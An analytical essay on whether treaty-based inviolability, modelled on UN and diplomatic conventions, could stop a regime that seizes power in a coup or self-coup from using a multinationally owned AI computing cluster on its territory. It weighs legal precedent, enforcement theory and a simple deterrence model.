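# Whether Treaty-Based Inviolability Can Restrain a Host Regime That Seizes Power Unlawfully

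## What inviolability promises, and what a seizure of power does to the promise

Inviolability is the legal rule that bars a state's police, soldiers and officials from entering certain buildings on its own territory without the occupant's consent. Embassies and United Nations offices have it. Some writers on AI governance want several states to jointly own the largest AI clusters (large data centres of specialised chips that train or run advanced AI models), so that no single government can use them to seize or keep power. Each cluster would still be on some state's territory. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), for instance, proposes spreading the clusters across the member countries, with half in the United States. A treaty could give such a building the legal status of an embassy.

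Suppose ten states own a computing cluster outside the capital of one of them, and the host has promised by treaty that its authorities will never enter without the director's consent. One night a group of officers arrests the president and occupies the ministries, and by morning they run the government. They could use the cluster to plan their operations and search the country's phone records for opponents, so they send a colonel and two trucks of soldiers to the gate, where the director shows him the treaty.

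The treaty binds the host state (the country where the cluster is located), but the colonel answers to the host regime (the people who actually control that country's government and forces at the time).

### The treaty texts

The standard wording comes from two treaties. Section 3 of the *Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations* (1946) makes UN premises inviolable. It also bars ministers, officials, courts and parliaments from searching or taking the organisation's property, or subjecting it to "any other form of interference", wherever the property is and whoever holds it. A court order or an act of parliament therefore gives a host no more right to interfere than sending soldiers would. Section 4 extends inviolability to archives and to all documents that the UN holds, wherever they are. Anyone drafting protection for model weights, the stored numbers that make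 up a trained AI model, would probably start with Section 4, because weights can be carried out of the building on a drive.

Article 22 of the *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (1961) requires more of the host where embassies are concerned. The host's agents may not enter without the consent of the head of mission, and they may not search or requisition anything inside. The host also has a "special duty" to take all appropriate steps to protect the premises against intrusion or damage by others. Eileen Denza's 2009 introduction to the treaty for the UN, also titled *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, allows no exception for emergencies or for a mission that has abused its status. Under Article 45, the duty to respect and protect the building continues even if the two states break off relations or go to war.

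Neither treaty currently covers an AI cluster. The 1946 convention applies to the UN, and the 1961 convention applies to missions that represent a state, negotiate and report home. Article 41 of the 1961 convention bars a mission from using its premises in ways incompatible with those functions, so a hall of AI chips in an embassy compound would be hard to justify. The cluster's owners would need a host agreement, a treaty between the host state and the organisation that runs the cluster. They could model it on the 1946 convention or its 1947 counterpart for the UN's specialised agencies. According to UIA's *Convention on Privileges and Immunities of Specialized Agencies* (1988), an appendix to a collection of statutes of international associations, both have often served as models when a government invites a new intergovernmental organisation to set up its headquarters. A protected cluster,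 then, is an AI cluster under multinational control whose premises such a treaty makes inviolable.

Copying the conventions uncritically would leave gaps, though. Neither guarantees a supply of electricity. The 1946 convention mentions public utilities only to establish that the UN pays for them, and the nearest provision in the 1961 convention is a general duty to give a mission "full facilities" for its work. Diplomats can work for a while without electricity, but a cluster can't run at all. The second gap is staffing. Article 9 of the diplomatic convention lets a host reject any member of a mission at any time without giving reasons, and a regime with that power over a cluster's engineers could lawfully remove them all. The 1946 convention has no equivalent article, which makes it the better model on this point.

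### Why the obligation outlives the government

Under international law, the treaty still binds the state after the colonel seizes power, even though his movement never signed it and has abolished the constitution under which the old government did. The party to a treaty is the state, which continues when its government changes, however the change came about.

Lawyers usually cite the Tinoco case, a 1923 arbitration between Great Britain and Costa Rica published in Reports of International Arbitral Awards as *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims*. In January 1917 Federico Tinoco, Costa Rica's secretary of war, used the army and navy to depose President Alfredo González, claiming that González was seeking re-election against a constitutional limit. Tinoco held an election, won it by about 61,000 votes to 259, replaced the constitution and governed until August 1919, when he resigned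 and left for Europe. The next government passed a Law of Nullities cancelling his contracts. Britain objected on behalf of a bank and an oil company. Costa Rica argued, among other things, that a government founded in breach of the 1871 constitution could not have bound the country.

William H. Taft, Chief Justice of the United States and sole arbitrator, rejected that defence. He reasoned that every revolution breaks the old constitution, so obedience to it cannot decide who counts as a government. He asked whether the new rulers actually governed and whether any rival government opposed them. The refusal of the United States, Britain, France and Italy to recognise Tinoco did not settle the matter either, and twenty other governments had recognised him. The American refusal was based on the illegal way he came to power, so it was weak evidence of whether he was in control.

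The owners of a cluster want to hold a usurper to a lawful government's treaty, whereas Taft had to decide whether a lawful government must answer for a usurper's dealings. Their support comes mostly from the authorities he relied on. He quoted the jurist John Bassett Moore's statement that "though the government changes, the nation remains, with rights and obligations unimpaired". He also quoted Edwin Borchard's view that a de facto government, one that rules in fact whatever its legal title, takes over the debts of the government it displaced. The principle that a nation's obligations survive a change of government is well settled.

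Tinoco had governed peacefully for two years before Taft judged his government real, whereas the officers in the example have held the ministries for only a few hours and may lose power within days. The host state still owes the same duty, because the state itself has not changed. But the deposed foreign minister, who would confirm the treaty, commands no soldiers, and the officers who do may not yet count as a government.

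The regime might try a legal route and nationalise the cluster by emergency decree. Under Articles 26 and 27 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a state must perform its treaties in good faith and cannot invoke its internal law to justify failing to do so. Taft had already observed that if Congress repeals a treaty by statute, the Supreme Court cannot enforce the rights foreigners held under it, while an international tribunal would treat the repeal as having no effect. The cluster's owners could therefore lose in every court in the host country and still have a valid claim under international law.

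Article 27 has one exception, Article 46, which sometimes allows a state to disown its consent to a treaty because that consent plainly violated a fundamental domestic rule about who may conclude treaties. A regime could search the old government's paperwork for such a flaw, so the owners have good reason to insist on full ratification at the start. They would also do well to put the inviolability clause in both the host agreement and the treaty that founds their organisation, because the convention governs treaties between states, including those that set up international organisations. It does not itself apply to an agreement between a state and an organisation, although Article 3 preserves the legal force of such agreements.

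### What the owners can do about a breach

So the director has an excellent case. The other nine states can protest, recall their ambassadors or expel the host's. They can also take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally break an obligation to the host, such as suspending a trade agreement, but are lawful as a proportionate response to its breach. Denza credits much of the success of diplomatic law to reciprocity. Every state has diplomats abroad, "in a sense hostages", who may suffer if it mistreats the foreign diplomats it hosts. A cluster lacks that protection. Even if each of the ten owners hosted one, the other nine would gain little by raiding buildings they already partly own.

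International courts can hear the dispute only if the host has consented, usually in advance. The United States could sue Iran over the seizure of its Tehran embassy because both countries had accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, by joining an optional protocol to the 1961 convention. Under Section 30 of the 1946 convention, if the UN and a member state disagree, the UN asks the ICJ for an advisory opinion, which both must accept as decisive.

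The International Court of Justice's advisory opinion *Obligations of Israel in Relation to the Presence and Activities* (2025) dealt with the UN's work in the occupied Palestinian territory. Ten of the eleven judges agreed that Israel must respect the inviolability of all UN premises, including those of UNRWA, the agency for Palestinian refugees, as UN News' *Israel is obliged to let aid flow into Occupied Palestinian Territory* (2025) reported. The court also held that UN immunities continue during armed conflict, and that a state which suspects abuse must use the convention's own dispute procedure, according to the summary in *ICJ Advisory Opinion Key Conclusions Relating to UNRWA* (2025). Völkerrechtsblog's *The UN in the Line of Fire* (2026), a legal commentary, finds the reasoning largely sound but some issues still ambiguous, and discusses the inviolability of premises in particular.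 Israel's foreign ministry responded that it "categorically rejects" the opinion. The dispute arose from war and occupation, not an unlawful seizure of power, so it is weak evidence of how a junta would behave. It does show that a government can lose almost unanimously on this rule and carry on. A cluster's owners might not even get an opinion, because only authorised UN organs and agencies can request one.

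That leaves the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force, though any of its five permanent members can veto either. A host regime is safe from Council action if one of the five is its patron, and safer still if the host is itself a permanent member. Under Forethought's plan, the state with half the data centres would be a permanent member.

These remedies can also be slow. Taft gave his award more than six years after Tinoco's coup and four years after Tinoco had gone, and even then Britain won little besides the argument about continuity. Taft found the oil concession invalid under Tinoco's own constitution. The bank had knowingly paid out money for the private use of Tinoco and his brother, and it received only a mortgage on the brother's estate.

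None of this physically protects the premises, which Article 22 makes the host responsible for guarding. In the example, the police at the gate work for the interior ministry, which the officers seized last night.

### Kinds of seizure, kinds of interference, and the test

An unlawful seizure of power means taking or keeping control of a state in breach of its constitution. The officers in the example carry out a military coup. A leader who holds office lawfully but shuts down the legislature or the courts to rule without them carries out a self-coup. A president who loses an election and refuses to leave also seizes power unlawfully. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) lists heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects among the people most likely to use AI for a coup, and warns that this could happen in established democracies too.

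The host's obligation is the same in each case, since inviolability does not depend on who orders the entry. The cases differ in how easily outsiders can see that something has gone wrong. After a military coup, foreign governments have to decide whether to deal with the new leaders. After a self-coup, the same president remains in office, perhaps the one who signed the host agreement, so foreign governments face no decision about recognition. The case of a defeated president is even less clear, because he remains the lawful head of the executive until his term ends and could order troops into the cluster weeks before then.

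The regime's interference with the cluster can also take different forms. The clearest breach is to enter the site and use the cluster, with soldiers taking the building and engineers, willing or not, running the regime's work on the chips. The regime can also lay siege without entering, by surrounding the site or cutting off its power, water or staff. A siege is hard to reconcile with the duties to protect the premises and provide facilities, and with the ban on "any other form of interference", but the regime's lawyers could contest this, particularly if the host agreement doesn't mention electricity. Finally, the regime can force a shutdown, by ordering the operator to switch the machines off or by disabling them itself, so that the other owners cannot use them against it.

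Shared ownership is meant to stop any one government from using the cluster to take or keep power, so the safeguard succeeds if the regime cannot use the cluster, even if nobody else can either. It succeeds if tanks surround the building and the electricity is off, though the owners have lost an enormous investment and the host has broken its word. It also succeeds if soldiers occupy the building but the machines no longer work. It fails if the staff give in during a siege and run the regime's computing jobs in return for electricity or safe passage. Use must include training or running other models on the captured chips, and copying the weights to run them elsewhere. A favourable court judgment several years later does not change whether the safeguard succeeded.

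People who have thought about the problem disagree over what, if anything, would keep the colonel's superiors from using the cluster. Their views come down to four positions:

- Legal status cannot restrain a faction that has already broken its own constitution, because a treaty is one more law for it to break.
- A breach would cost the regime reputation, money and allies, and the prospect of those costs restrains it.
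- Legal status works through the soldiers, police and technicians who must carry out the order, some of whom will refuse an order that is plainly illegal.
- Legal status is an alarm that tells the other owners when to act, and the restraint comes from technical disablement, meaning any method by which they can make the cluster or its models unusable after the regime has taken the building.

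## The case that legal status cannot restrain a faction that has broken its own constitution

Sceptics see little reason why the colonel would stop at the gate because of the legal document the director is showing him. He broke his oath to the constitution a few hours ago, when he helped to arrest the president who held office under it. He never swore to this second document, and most people in the country have never read it.

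This reaction rests on four arguments that people often conflate. The selection argument is that anyone who attempts a coup has already shown that they care little about legality. The a fortiori argument (Latin for "all the more so") is that a treaty has fewer local enforcers than a constitution, so it won't stop people whom a constitution failed to stop. The possession argument is that whoever controls a place decides what happens there. The stakes argument is that people who face prison or death if they fail won't give up an advantage to comply with a treaty. The possession and stakes arguments mostly hold up. The selection argument needs narrowing, and the a fortiori argument fails.

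### Parchment barriers

The sceptics' best-known phrase, "parchment barriers", comes from James Madison. In *The Federalist 48* (1788), he argued that marking out the limits of each branch of government in a constitution was not enough to protect against "the encroaching spirit of power", and he cited the experience of the American states. Virginia's constitution declared that the legislature, the executive and the courts should be separate. But, as Thomas Jefferson had complained, the judges and the executive depended on the legislature for their livelihood, so they were in no position to resist when it took over their work. In Pennsylvania, an official review in 1783 and 1784 found that the legislature had violated the right to jury trial, changed judicial salaries that the constitution fixed, and passed laws without first printing the bills for the public to consider.

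Madison was writing about the branches of a single government, and he feared legislatures more than soldiers. He expected attempts at usurpation by the executive or the courts to "immediately betray and defeat themselves", because their powers had clearer limits. A rule against entering a building is about as clear as a limit can be, so a raid on a cluster would at least be easy to recognise. But someone must still be able to resist it, and a cluster has the same weakness as Virginia, because it depends on the host for electricity, visas and police protection.

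The modern version of the doubt comes from the American law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, in *The Limits of International Law* (2005). *The Limits of International Law Fifteen Years Later* (Goldsmith and Posner, 2021) restates their argument that states keep treaties while that serves their interests, and break them when interests or the balance of power change. They take a state's interest to be whatever its leaders prefer, which they admit is a simplification. On this view, a coup can remove support for a host agreement overnight. The old government signed because it wanted a share in the cluster, but the officers who now decide may want all of it, or may want it switched off.

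Goldsmith and Posner also argue that cooperation between two states is sturdier than cooperation among many, which would make a cluster with ten owners harder to protect. In an earlier article, *A Theory of Customary International Law* (1999), they examined diplomatic immunity, neutrality and two areas of maritime law. They concluded that most of the supposed rules describe what states would have done anyway, and that the rest depend on coercion or on repeated dealings between pairs of states. A cluster lacks the reciprocity that protects embassies, so its owners can't rely on such dealings to protect it.

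The sceptics sometimes claim more support from this theory than it provides. Goldsmith and Posner deny ever having claimed that international law is unreal or unimportant. They excluded any preference for obeying the law from their model to see how much interests alone could explain, and they left open whether leaders have such a preference. Even a ruler who acts purely from interest will keep a treaty if he would lose more than he gained by breaking it, so the theory supports the sceptics only where a breach would benefit him. *The Promise of International Law* (2006), Andrew Guzman's review of their book, also assumes rational self-interest and concludes that states have a reason to comply, because a reputation for compliance is valuable.

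### Who attempts a coup

Most governments would never consider raiding a cluster they partly own. The inviolability clause matters when somebody much worse takes over, and the selection argument is strongest in that case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one officer in ten cares nothing for legality, and that such officers are ten times as likely as the others to join a coup. They would then make up just over half of the plotters. The owners could infer little about these people from governments' generally good record of respecting embassies, because most of that record comes from governments that took office in other ways.

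With the same numbers, however, nearly half of the plotters care about legality to some degree. They have broken one law for a particular reason and may keep others. In October 1958 President Iskandar Mirza of Pakistan abolished the constitution, dissolved the national and provincial assemblies and declared martial law. Mahmud (1994), in *Jurisprudence of Successful Treason*, says that his real motive was to head off representative government, with an election due the following February. Mirza then ordered that all existing laws remain in force and that the country be run as nearly as possible in line with the constitution he had just abolished. A regime has practical reasons for keeping existing laws, since it still wants people to pay their taxes and honour their contracts. But Mirza made all this subject to his regime's unlimited power to legislate, so it could discard any old law that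 no longer suited it.

Coup-makers also tried to justify about 93 per cent of the 106 successful coups between 1975 and 2014, according to the public statements that Yukawa, Kushima and Hidaka (2019) collected in *Coups, Justification, and Democracy*. They appealed to democracy (a category that includes human rights and the rule of law), to the state of the economy, or to corruption and disorder. They rarely mentioned the army's own grievances, although scholars often identify those as the cause. The Nigerian officer Sani Abacha complained of economic mismanagement when he took part in a coup in 1985. When he seized power in 1993, after foreign governments had begun to condemn coups as undemocratic, he promised democracy.

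These statements show that coup-makers want approval, but they are weak evidence that law restrains them. A broadcast takes almost no effort, while staying out of a useful building could mean giving up a major advantage. Ibrahim Baré Maïnassara took power in Niger in 1996 even though, by his own account, he knew that his coup would win no applause abroad.

Usurpers seem to break the laws that stand between them and power, and to keep those that help them govern or barely hinder them. So a treaty protecting a cluster that only designed medicines might survive a coup. The selection argument still holds for a cluster that could plan the regime's operations and trace its opponents, which is the kind that worries people who propose international ownership. But the argument fits some usurpers better than others. A president who sincerely believes that officials have stolen an election from him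 may think he is defending the constitution, and he hasn't shown the same indifference to law as the colonel.

### Whether the treaty is the weaker barrier

Judges, voters and officials under oath defend a constitution from inside the country, while the treaty has only a director with a document and nine governments abroad to defend it. The a fortiori argument is that if plotters have overcome the constitution's defenders, the treaty's weaker defenders won't restrain them.

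This case assumes that somebody enforces the constitution strongly. Goldsmith and Levinson (2009), in *Law for States*, argue that constitutional law and international law share the same enforcement problem. A state can send the police after a burglar, but no higher authority can send police after a government that breaks a treaty or its own constitution. Courts can't coerce the rest of the government because they have neither soldiers nor money. Both kinds of law last only if powerful people have their own reasons to keep them, either because the rules serve them in the long run or because they have come to believe in the rules. Since nobody outside the government could enforce its limits, Madison wanted the officials in each branch to have personal motives for defending their own powers. Levinson (2024), in *Law for Leviathan*, later developed the comparison between the two kinds of law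 into a book.

Judges' conduct after coups supports this. Mahmud examined all the known cases in which courts in former colonies with English-style common law ruled on whether a coup was valid. The cases run from Pakistan in 1958 to Bophuthatswana, a nominally independent South African homeland, in 1989. With one exception, the judges upheld every usurping regime that was still in power. Nigerian judges defied their military government in 1970, but it rebuked them and they capitulated. If the constitution is such a weak barrier once a seizure has succeeded, getting past it shows little about how the plotters would fare against a stronger one.

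The constitution and the treaty also have different enforcers. Officers who stage a coup can arrest the president, close the courts and take command of the police, but they can't arrest the finance ministers of nine other countries, who still control their own banks and ports. The inference that a faction able to break its constitution can even more easily break a treaty would hold only if the foreign enforcers had the same kinds of power as the domestic ones, but less of it. A junta that has beaten every opponent at home might still depend on one of the cluster's owners for its fuel.

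Even if the step fails, it doesn't follow that the treaty will succeed where the constitution didn't. Goldsmith and Levinson take no position on which kind of law works better, but they give one reason to expect more trouble with treaties. Interests and values differ more between countries than between groups within a country, so governments find it harder to agree that a violation has happened and to act together against it. A small group of owners with similar interests should therefore find this easier than a group as broad as the UN. Even among nine governments, though, one or two might privately welcome the new regime.

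### Who holds the building

The colonel's men can take the gate, the road and the electricity substation within an hour. After that the director needs the colonel's permission to leave, so the sceptic sees no point in discussing who has the right to be there.

Pakistan's Supreme Court adopted a similar view as legal doctrine when it ruled on Mirza's coup in *State v. Dosso*. It relied on the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen's theory that a successful revolution creates a new legal order. The court reasoned that the old constitution would have condemned the coup's organisers as traitors if they had failed, but that their success made the coup legal. On this view, law depends on who is in control, so a law can hardly determine who that is.

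In the same judgment, the court accepted, as Taft had, that the state survives a revolution. A regime that relies on this doctrine therefore takes on the old treaties too, though this does not restore the owners' access to the building.

*Data embassies* (Nighat, 2026), an essay in Internet Policy Review, makes the possession argument against a similar arrangement, in which countries keep vital government data on servers abroad under their own laws. Nighat calls this a bet that legal jurisdiction can take the place of physical control. The bet depends on a strong treaty, a stable host and the goodwill of the private companies that run the equipment, and the data embassy fails if any one of these does. The owners of a protected cluster would be relying on the treaty after the host's stability had already failed.

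Nighat gives no example of a host forcing its way into a data embassy. Much of the essay concerns another weakness, which is that governments buying this kind of sovereignty still depend on foreign chips, cloud platforms and software. That dependence could help the owners, because the colonel would inherit it. People in other countries may hold the keys that decrypt the model weights and control the software updates and spare parts. The possession argument is right that he controls who can enter the site, but he can use the machines only if the owners have left everything he needs inside, including engineers who know how to run them.

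The new regime also wants recognition by other states, the country's reserves in foreign banks and credit from foreign lenders, none of which its soldiers can seize. Recognition lets a government make treaties, exchange ambassadors and take part in international organisations, as Goldsmith and Levinson note. To obtain these, the officers have to present themselves as the government of the same continuing state, which gives them a reason to keep at least some of its treaties, so that others believe them.

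But they needn't keep all of them. They could honour the country's debts and trade agreements and still break into the cluster, and lenders who were being paid might not object. The incentive is even weaker after a self-coup, because the president already has the UN seat, the reserves and the credit, and keeps them unless other governments act. The regime could also start using the cluster within days, while negotiations over recognition and loans may take months.

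### What the plotters stand to lose

The officers in the example become the government if their coup succeeds and traitors if it fails. *Dosso* stated both halves of that rule, and Mahmud's survey includes a case that applied the second, in which the court in Bophuthatswana treated a failed coup as treason. Entering a building without the director's consent is a minor offence compared with treason. Officers who may soon be executed have little reason to fear an adverse opinion from the International Court of Justice two years later, or a compensation claim that some later government will have to settle.

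But plotters who fear losing also have reason to care about anything that might make them lose. If they expect a raid on the cluster to bring nine governments in on the arrested president's side, or to convince a wavering garrison that the coup has gone too far, they may leave the building alone out of the same fear the sceptic describes. The stakes argument therefore holds against penalties that arrive late or do little harm, but not against a response that could decide the struggle in its first few days, if the plotters believe one is coming.

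The stakes also vary between usurpers. Tinoco resigned and left for Europe, and a ruler who can go into exile has less need of a desperate last measure than a defeated president who expects to be prosecuted as soon as he leaves office. The stakes also fall with time, because once a regime is secure, the threat of a treason trial recedes and its leaders can weigh the cluster against loans and alliances. But by then they may already have used the cluster to secure their power.

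## The case that the costs of a breach restrain the regime

Even if the officers who sent the colonel care nothing for the treaty, they may call him back because they fear what the other nine owners would do if he went in. On this view, treaties restrain rulers through the consequences of breaking them. This is compatible with most of what the sceptics believe about the character of coup-makers, since it requires only that the officers weigh what they would gain from the cluster against what they would lose.

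### Why states keep their treaties

The American lawyer Louis Henkin gave the classic account in *How Nations Behave* (1968). He observed that states keep the great majority of their international obligations even though no world police force makes them, and he argued that they do so because they usually lose more than they gain from a breach. A government that breaks an obligation can expect the injured state to respond and other states to distrust it, and it weakens an orderly system that it relies on itself.

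The political scientist Robert Keohane explained in *After Hegemony* (1984) why governments value shared rules and institutions. These take years to build and are hard to replace, so a government that undermines them may lose their benefits for a long time. A government known for breaking its word also finds fewer partners for future agreements.

Andrew Guzman, who reviewed Goldsmith and Posner's book, turned these ideas into a full theory in *How International Law Works* (2008). He assumes that states are selfish and don't value law for its own sake. They may still comply because they fear that other parties will stop complying too (reciprocity) or punish them (retaliation), or because they need future partners to trust them (reputation). *The rational enforcement of international law* (Thompson 2009) explains that Guzman relies mostly on reputation. He thinks the other two work well mainly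 between pairs of states, because when many states share a treaty, each would rather leave the burden of punishment to the others.

Guzman admits that reputation also often fails to restrain states. A state will break a commitment if it gains more from doing so than its reputation is worth, which is likely when its security is at stake. Some rulers don't expect to need anyone's trust later, and some states have such a bad reputation already that another violation hardly matters. Others would rather look tough than reliable. Thompson finds this discouraging for a theory meant to show that reputation supports the law. A junta on the night of its coup has more to gain from a breach than its reputation is worth, and perhaps meets the other conditions too.

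The theory also works less well for treaties with many members. Opinio Juris' *Reputational Capital and the International Criminal Court* (2008), a comment on Guzman's book, argues that none of his three mechanisms really applies to some of these treaties, such as the one that founded the International Criminal Court. A government can defy that court without taking anything from the other members, but a government that seizes a cluster takes property that nine other members paid for. This makes retaliation more likely than it would be under most treaties of that size.

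### Who imposes the costs, and how soon

A breach could bring reputational, economic and alliance costs, and these differ in who imposes them, who suffers and how long they take.

A raid damages the host's reputation without anyone having to organise a response. Each foreign government, bank and company that hears of it becomes less willing to trust the host, and asks for better security or stays away. Trust may fall within a day, but the officers won't feel the effect until they next need something that depends on it, such as a loan or a new treaty. They also escape some of the damage. If outsiders blame the junta alone, they will trust the country again when the junta falls, but if they blame the country, they will still distrust later governments after the officers have gone.

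Finance and trade ministries in the owners' countries impose most of the economic costs, and private lenders and suppliers add to them. If the owners already have the legal powers, they can freeze the host's foreign reserves within days, which makes it harder for the regime to pay for imports, including the army's fuel. A trade embargo takes longer to agree and to have an effect, and it hurts the public more than the officers, who will be among the last to run short. The owners can target the officers more precisely by freezing any money the officers hold abroad.

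The owners could also try to suspend the host from trade bodies and other economic organisations. *Compliance and Membership Value in International Economic Law* (2018), a legal note, argues that states benefit from cooperation itself, through reputation, coordination, participation and global standing. If so, a suspended member loses more than trade, although a junta that doesn't expect to stay in power for long may not care about its global standing.

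Losing allied military support hurts the army, so it is the consequence most likely to reach the people who ordered the raid. An allied government can stop sharing intelligence the same day and bring its military trainers home soon afterwards. If it withholds spare parts, the host's aircraft stop flying over the following months. Withdrawing a promise to defend the host matters only if somebody might attack it, but a junta with a hostile neighbour will think about that risk immediately. The allies' defence ministries may resist these measures because they have bases in the host country or need its help against a common enemy. A rival power might also offer to replace whatever the allies withdraw.

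These consequences are severe only if the host needs the owners more than they need the host. If an American president who had lost an election seized the half of the clusters that Forethought would put in the United States, many of the injured owners would depend on his armed forces for their defence, and some would probably decide that they couldn't risk a quarrel with him.

### A model of the decision

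A simple model shows how large the penalty for a breach would have to be to deter a faction. Suppose the faction values winning at V and losing at zero. It wins with probability p if it leaves the cluster alone, and with probability p + Δp if it uses the cluster. The penalty for a breach has size C, and r is the probability that anyone imposes it. A discount factor d, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of a delayed penalty, because rulers who may not last long care less about a loss next year than one today.

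If the faction leaves the cluster alone, it can expect p·V. If it breaches and wins, it gets V minus an expected penalty of r·d·C. If it breaches and loses, its leaders face prison or execution anyway, so the model ignores the penalty in that case. Breaching is therefore worth (p + Δp)·(V − r·d·C), and the faction breaches when

Δp·V > (p + Δp)·r·d·C

The left side is the value of the extra chance of winning. The right side is the penalty the faction expects, counting only the cases in which it wins. All the numbers in the table are invented.

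| Case | Gain from the breach | Expected penalty | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values: V = 100, p = 0.5, Δp = 0.2, r = 0.5, d = 0.8, C = 30 | 20 | 8.4 | Breach |
| Penalty much more likely: r = 0.9 | 20 | 15.1 | Breach |
| Penalty certain and immediate: r = 1, d = 1 | 20 | 21 | Refrain |
| Cluster less useful: Δp = 0.05, with the other starting values | 5 | 6.6 | Refrain |

In this example, raising the probability of punishment from 50 to 90 per cent doesn't protect the cluster. Only a certain and immediate penalty does, by a small margin. With the starting values, the original penalty is enough if the cluster adds less than about 7 percentage points to the faction's chance of winning. With r at 0.9, that threshold rises to about 14. The prospect of punishment could therefore protect a cluster that would be slightly useful in a coup, but would probably not protect one that could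 decide the outcome. To lower Δp, the owners would need technical measures, such as splitting the model weights between countries.

The faction's position before the breach matters too. Dividing both sides by V and by (p + Δp) turns the condition into

Δp/(p + Δp) > r·d·C/V

The left side is now the share of the faction's total chance of winning that comes from the cluster, and the right side is the share of the prize that the faction expects the penalty to destroy. With the starting values, these are 29 per cent and 12 per cent. If the faction has only a 10 per cent chance without the cluster and the cluster adds 20 points, two thirds of its total chance comes from the cluster, so the expected penalty would have to destroy two thirds of the prize to stop it. For a junta that is already 95 per cent sure of survival and could gain at most 3 points, the share is only about 3 per cent. The expected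 penalty therefore restrains secure regimes much better than desperate ones, although a secure regime may want the cluster for purposes other than survival.

In the model, the penalty comes after the struggle, but the owners might act while the result is still in doubt, by sending money to the arrested president's supporters or cutting off the junta's fuel. Suppose the cluster adds 0.2 to the faction's chances and this response takes away 0.16. The net gain is then worth only 4, less than the expected penalty of about 6.5, so the faction refrains if it expects the response.

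### What the treaty changes

The formula has no term for legality. The treaty matters mainly because it can raise r and C.

Treaty-based inviolability can raise r by making a breach unmistakable. If the cluster were an ordinary foreign-owned data centre, the officers could requisition it under emergency powers, promise compensation and leave foreign ministries to argue over whether the requisition was lawful. If a treaty forbids all entry without the director's consent, the ministries have little to argue about once soldiers enter without it.

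Thompson offers a reason why this clarity makes punishment more likely. In his model, a powerful state decides whether to sanction a violator, and other countries decide whether to support the sanctions. They may suspect the powerful state of using the law as cover for its own ambitions, and their opposition would harm it politically, on top of the material cost of the sanctions. Support is less risky for them when the rule is clear and the breach is obvious, and a state that expects support is more willing to act.

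The gain in clarity is probably largest after a self-coup. Foreign governments might spend months debating whether a president had the constitutional power to close the courts. They needn't settle that question to see that he has also sent troops into a building his country promised not to enter.

The treaty can raise C by giving the other owners standing as injured parties, which lets them lawfully take countermeasures. Heavier penalties then become available, and cautious officials have one less reason to object to them. The owners could also bring the penalty forward by writing it into their founding treaty. If the host's votes and its share of the cluster's income stop automatically on the day of a breach, the regime suffers that part of the penalty before nine cabinets have met to discuss the rest.

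None of this gives the owners new leverage. If they buy little from the host, lend it nothing and play no part in its defence, C will be small however obvious the breach is.

### A regime that has already been punished

C should count only the penalty that the regime suffers for the breach beyond what it already suffers for seizing power. This creates a serious objection, because foreign governments that disapprove of the coup may have frozen the junta's reserves and stopped their aid before the colonel reaches the gate, and they can't impose those penalties again for the breach.

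Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the owners could impose penalties worth 30 but have already used 25 to punish the coup. C is then only 5. In the last case in the table, where the cluster was of little use and the faction held back, the expected penalty falls from 6.6 to 1.1, so the faction breaches. Guzman's pariah states are in the same position because they have hardly any reputation left to lose.

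The reply is that many owners might not have punished the coup at all. A government may dislike a coup in a country that supplies its gas and still do nothing, because sanctions would hurt it more than the coup does. If the junta then takes the cluster, that government loses something of its own. In Thompson's model, a state imposes sanctions when its own loss from the violation exceeds the material and political losses it would suffer by acting. Suppose a neighbouring owner loses 2 from the coup, but would lose 5 in trade and 3 in diplomatic trouble by imposing sanctions. It does not respond to the coup. If it then loses another 12 when the junta takes its share of the cluster, that is more than the 8 it would lose by imposing sanctions, so it has good reason to act. Because it had imposed nothing before, its whole penalty counts towards the marginal cost of the breach.

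The same reasoning weakens the worry that each owner will leave the punishment to the others. Thompson points out that one state may have so much to gain from enforcing a rule that it will bear the whole burden itself. An owner with a 40 per cent stake is more likely to be in that position than any of ten equal partners. It may also own part of several clusters elsewhere and want the punishment to deter their hosts from breaking in. *Compliance and Membership Value in International Economic Law* makes the related point that dominant powers may accept great burdens to keep a shared system going because they value stability and predictability.

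But an injured owner also has a reason to bargain. The junta holds the chips and can offer each government continued access in return for recognition. The owner with the largest stake would lose most if the talks failed and somebody wrecked the machines, so it might settle. The others would then find it harder to keep up sanctions without it. Such a settlement defeats the purpose of shared ownership if it leaves the regime running its own work on the cluster.

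The owners must also decide, before any breach, how severely to punish the coup itself. If they impose every penalty on the day of the coup, they have none left to deter a breach. If they hold some back, they must treat the junta more gently than they otherwise would. They might, for example, keep buying its exports while the elected president is in prison, as long as its soldiers stay out of the building. They could instead punish the coup fully and offer to lift some sanctions for as long as the junta leaves the cluster alone, which would again give it something to lose.

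This difficulty is worst with the colonel's superiors, because their coup is obvious enough for others to punish at once. A president who has carried out a self-coup probably still has his loans, aid and allies. He can lose all of them by raiding the cluster, so the threat of a penalty should deter him more, unless his country is too powerful for anyone to dare impose one.

### Giving more people a stake

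*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Nick Bostrom, 2025) describes an arrangement in which a seizure would injure a much larger group than nine governments, including many people in the host country. Bostrom suggests that one or more companies should develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do, with shares on sale to investors around the world. Foreign governments, even rivals of the host, could buy shares, perhaps up to a limit such as 20 per cent for any one country.

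The host would probably be the United States. Its leaders would periodically promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreign shareholders to sell. Bostrom would like laws and treaties to contain these pledges, but thinks informal ones are better than nothing. The company would add the legal safeguards that oil and mining firms use in countries with unstable governments, such as holding some of its intellectual property through companies overseas. It could also keep some data centres and model weights abroad, so that a confiscation at home would not take everything it owns.

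The company would differ from a protected cluster because it would remain subject to the host's laws, and the police could enter with a warrant. Bostrom relies instead on the number of influential people who would lose money if the regime seized it. He compares this to multinational firms that bring in prominent local business families as co-investors when they build in countries with a weak rule of law. Unlike foreign governments, domestic shareholders are already in the capital, and a new regime may need their cooperation in its first week. But the regime could divide the shareholders by confiscating only the foreign shares, or by promising its supporters a larger part of the company.

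If the United States broke its promises, Bostrom notes, other governments might as a last resort seize the company's data centres on their own territory. This would restore some of the reciprocity that protects embassies. The seizures would hurt a government that wanted the whole business, but would matter less to a faction that needed only one building for a week.

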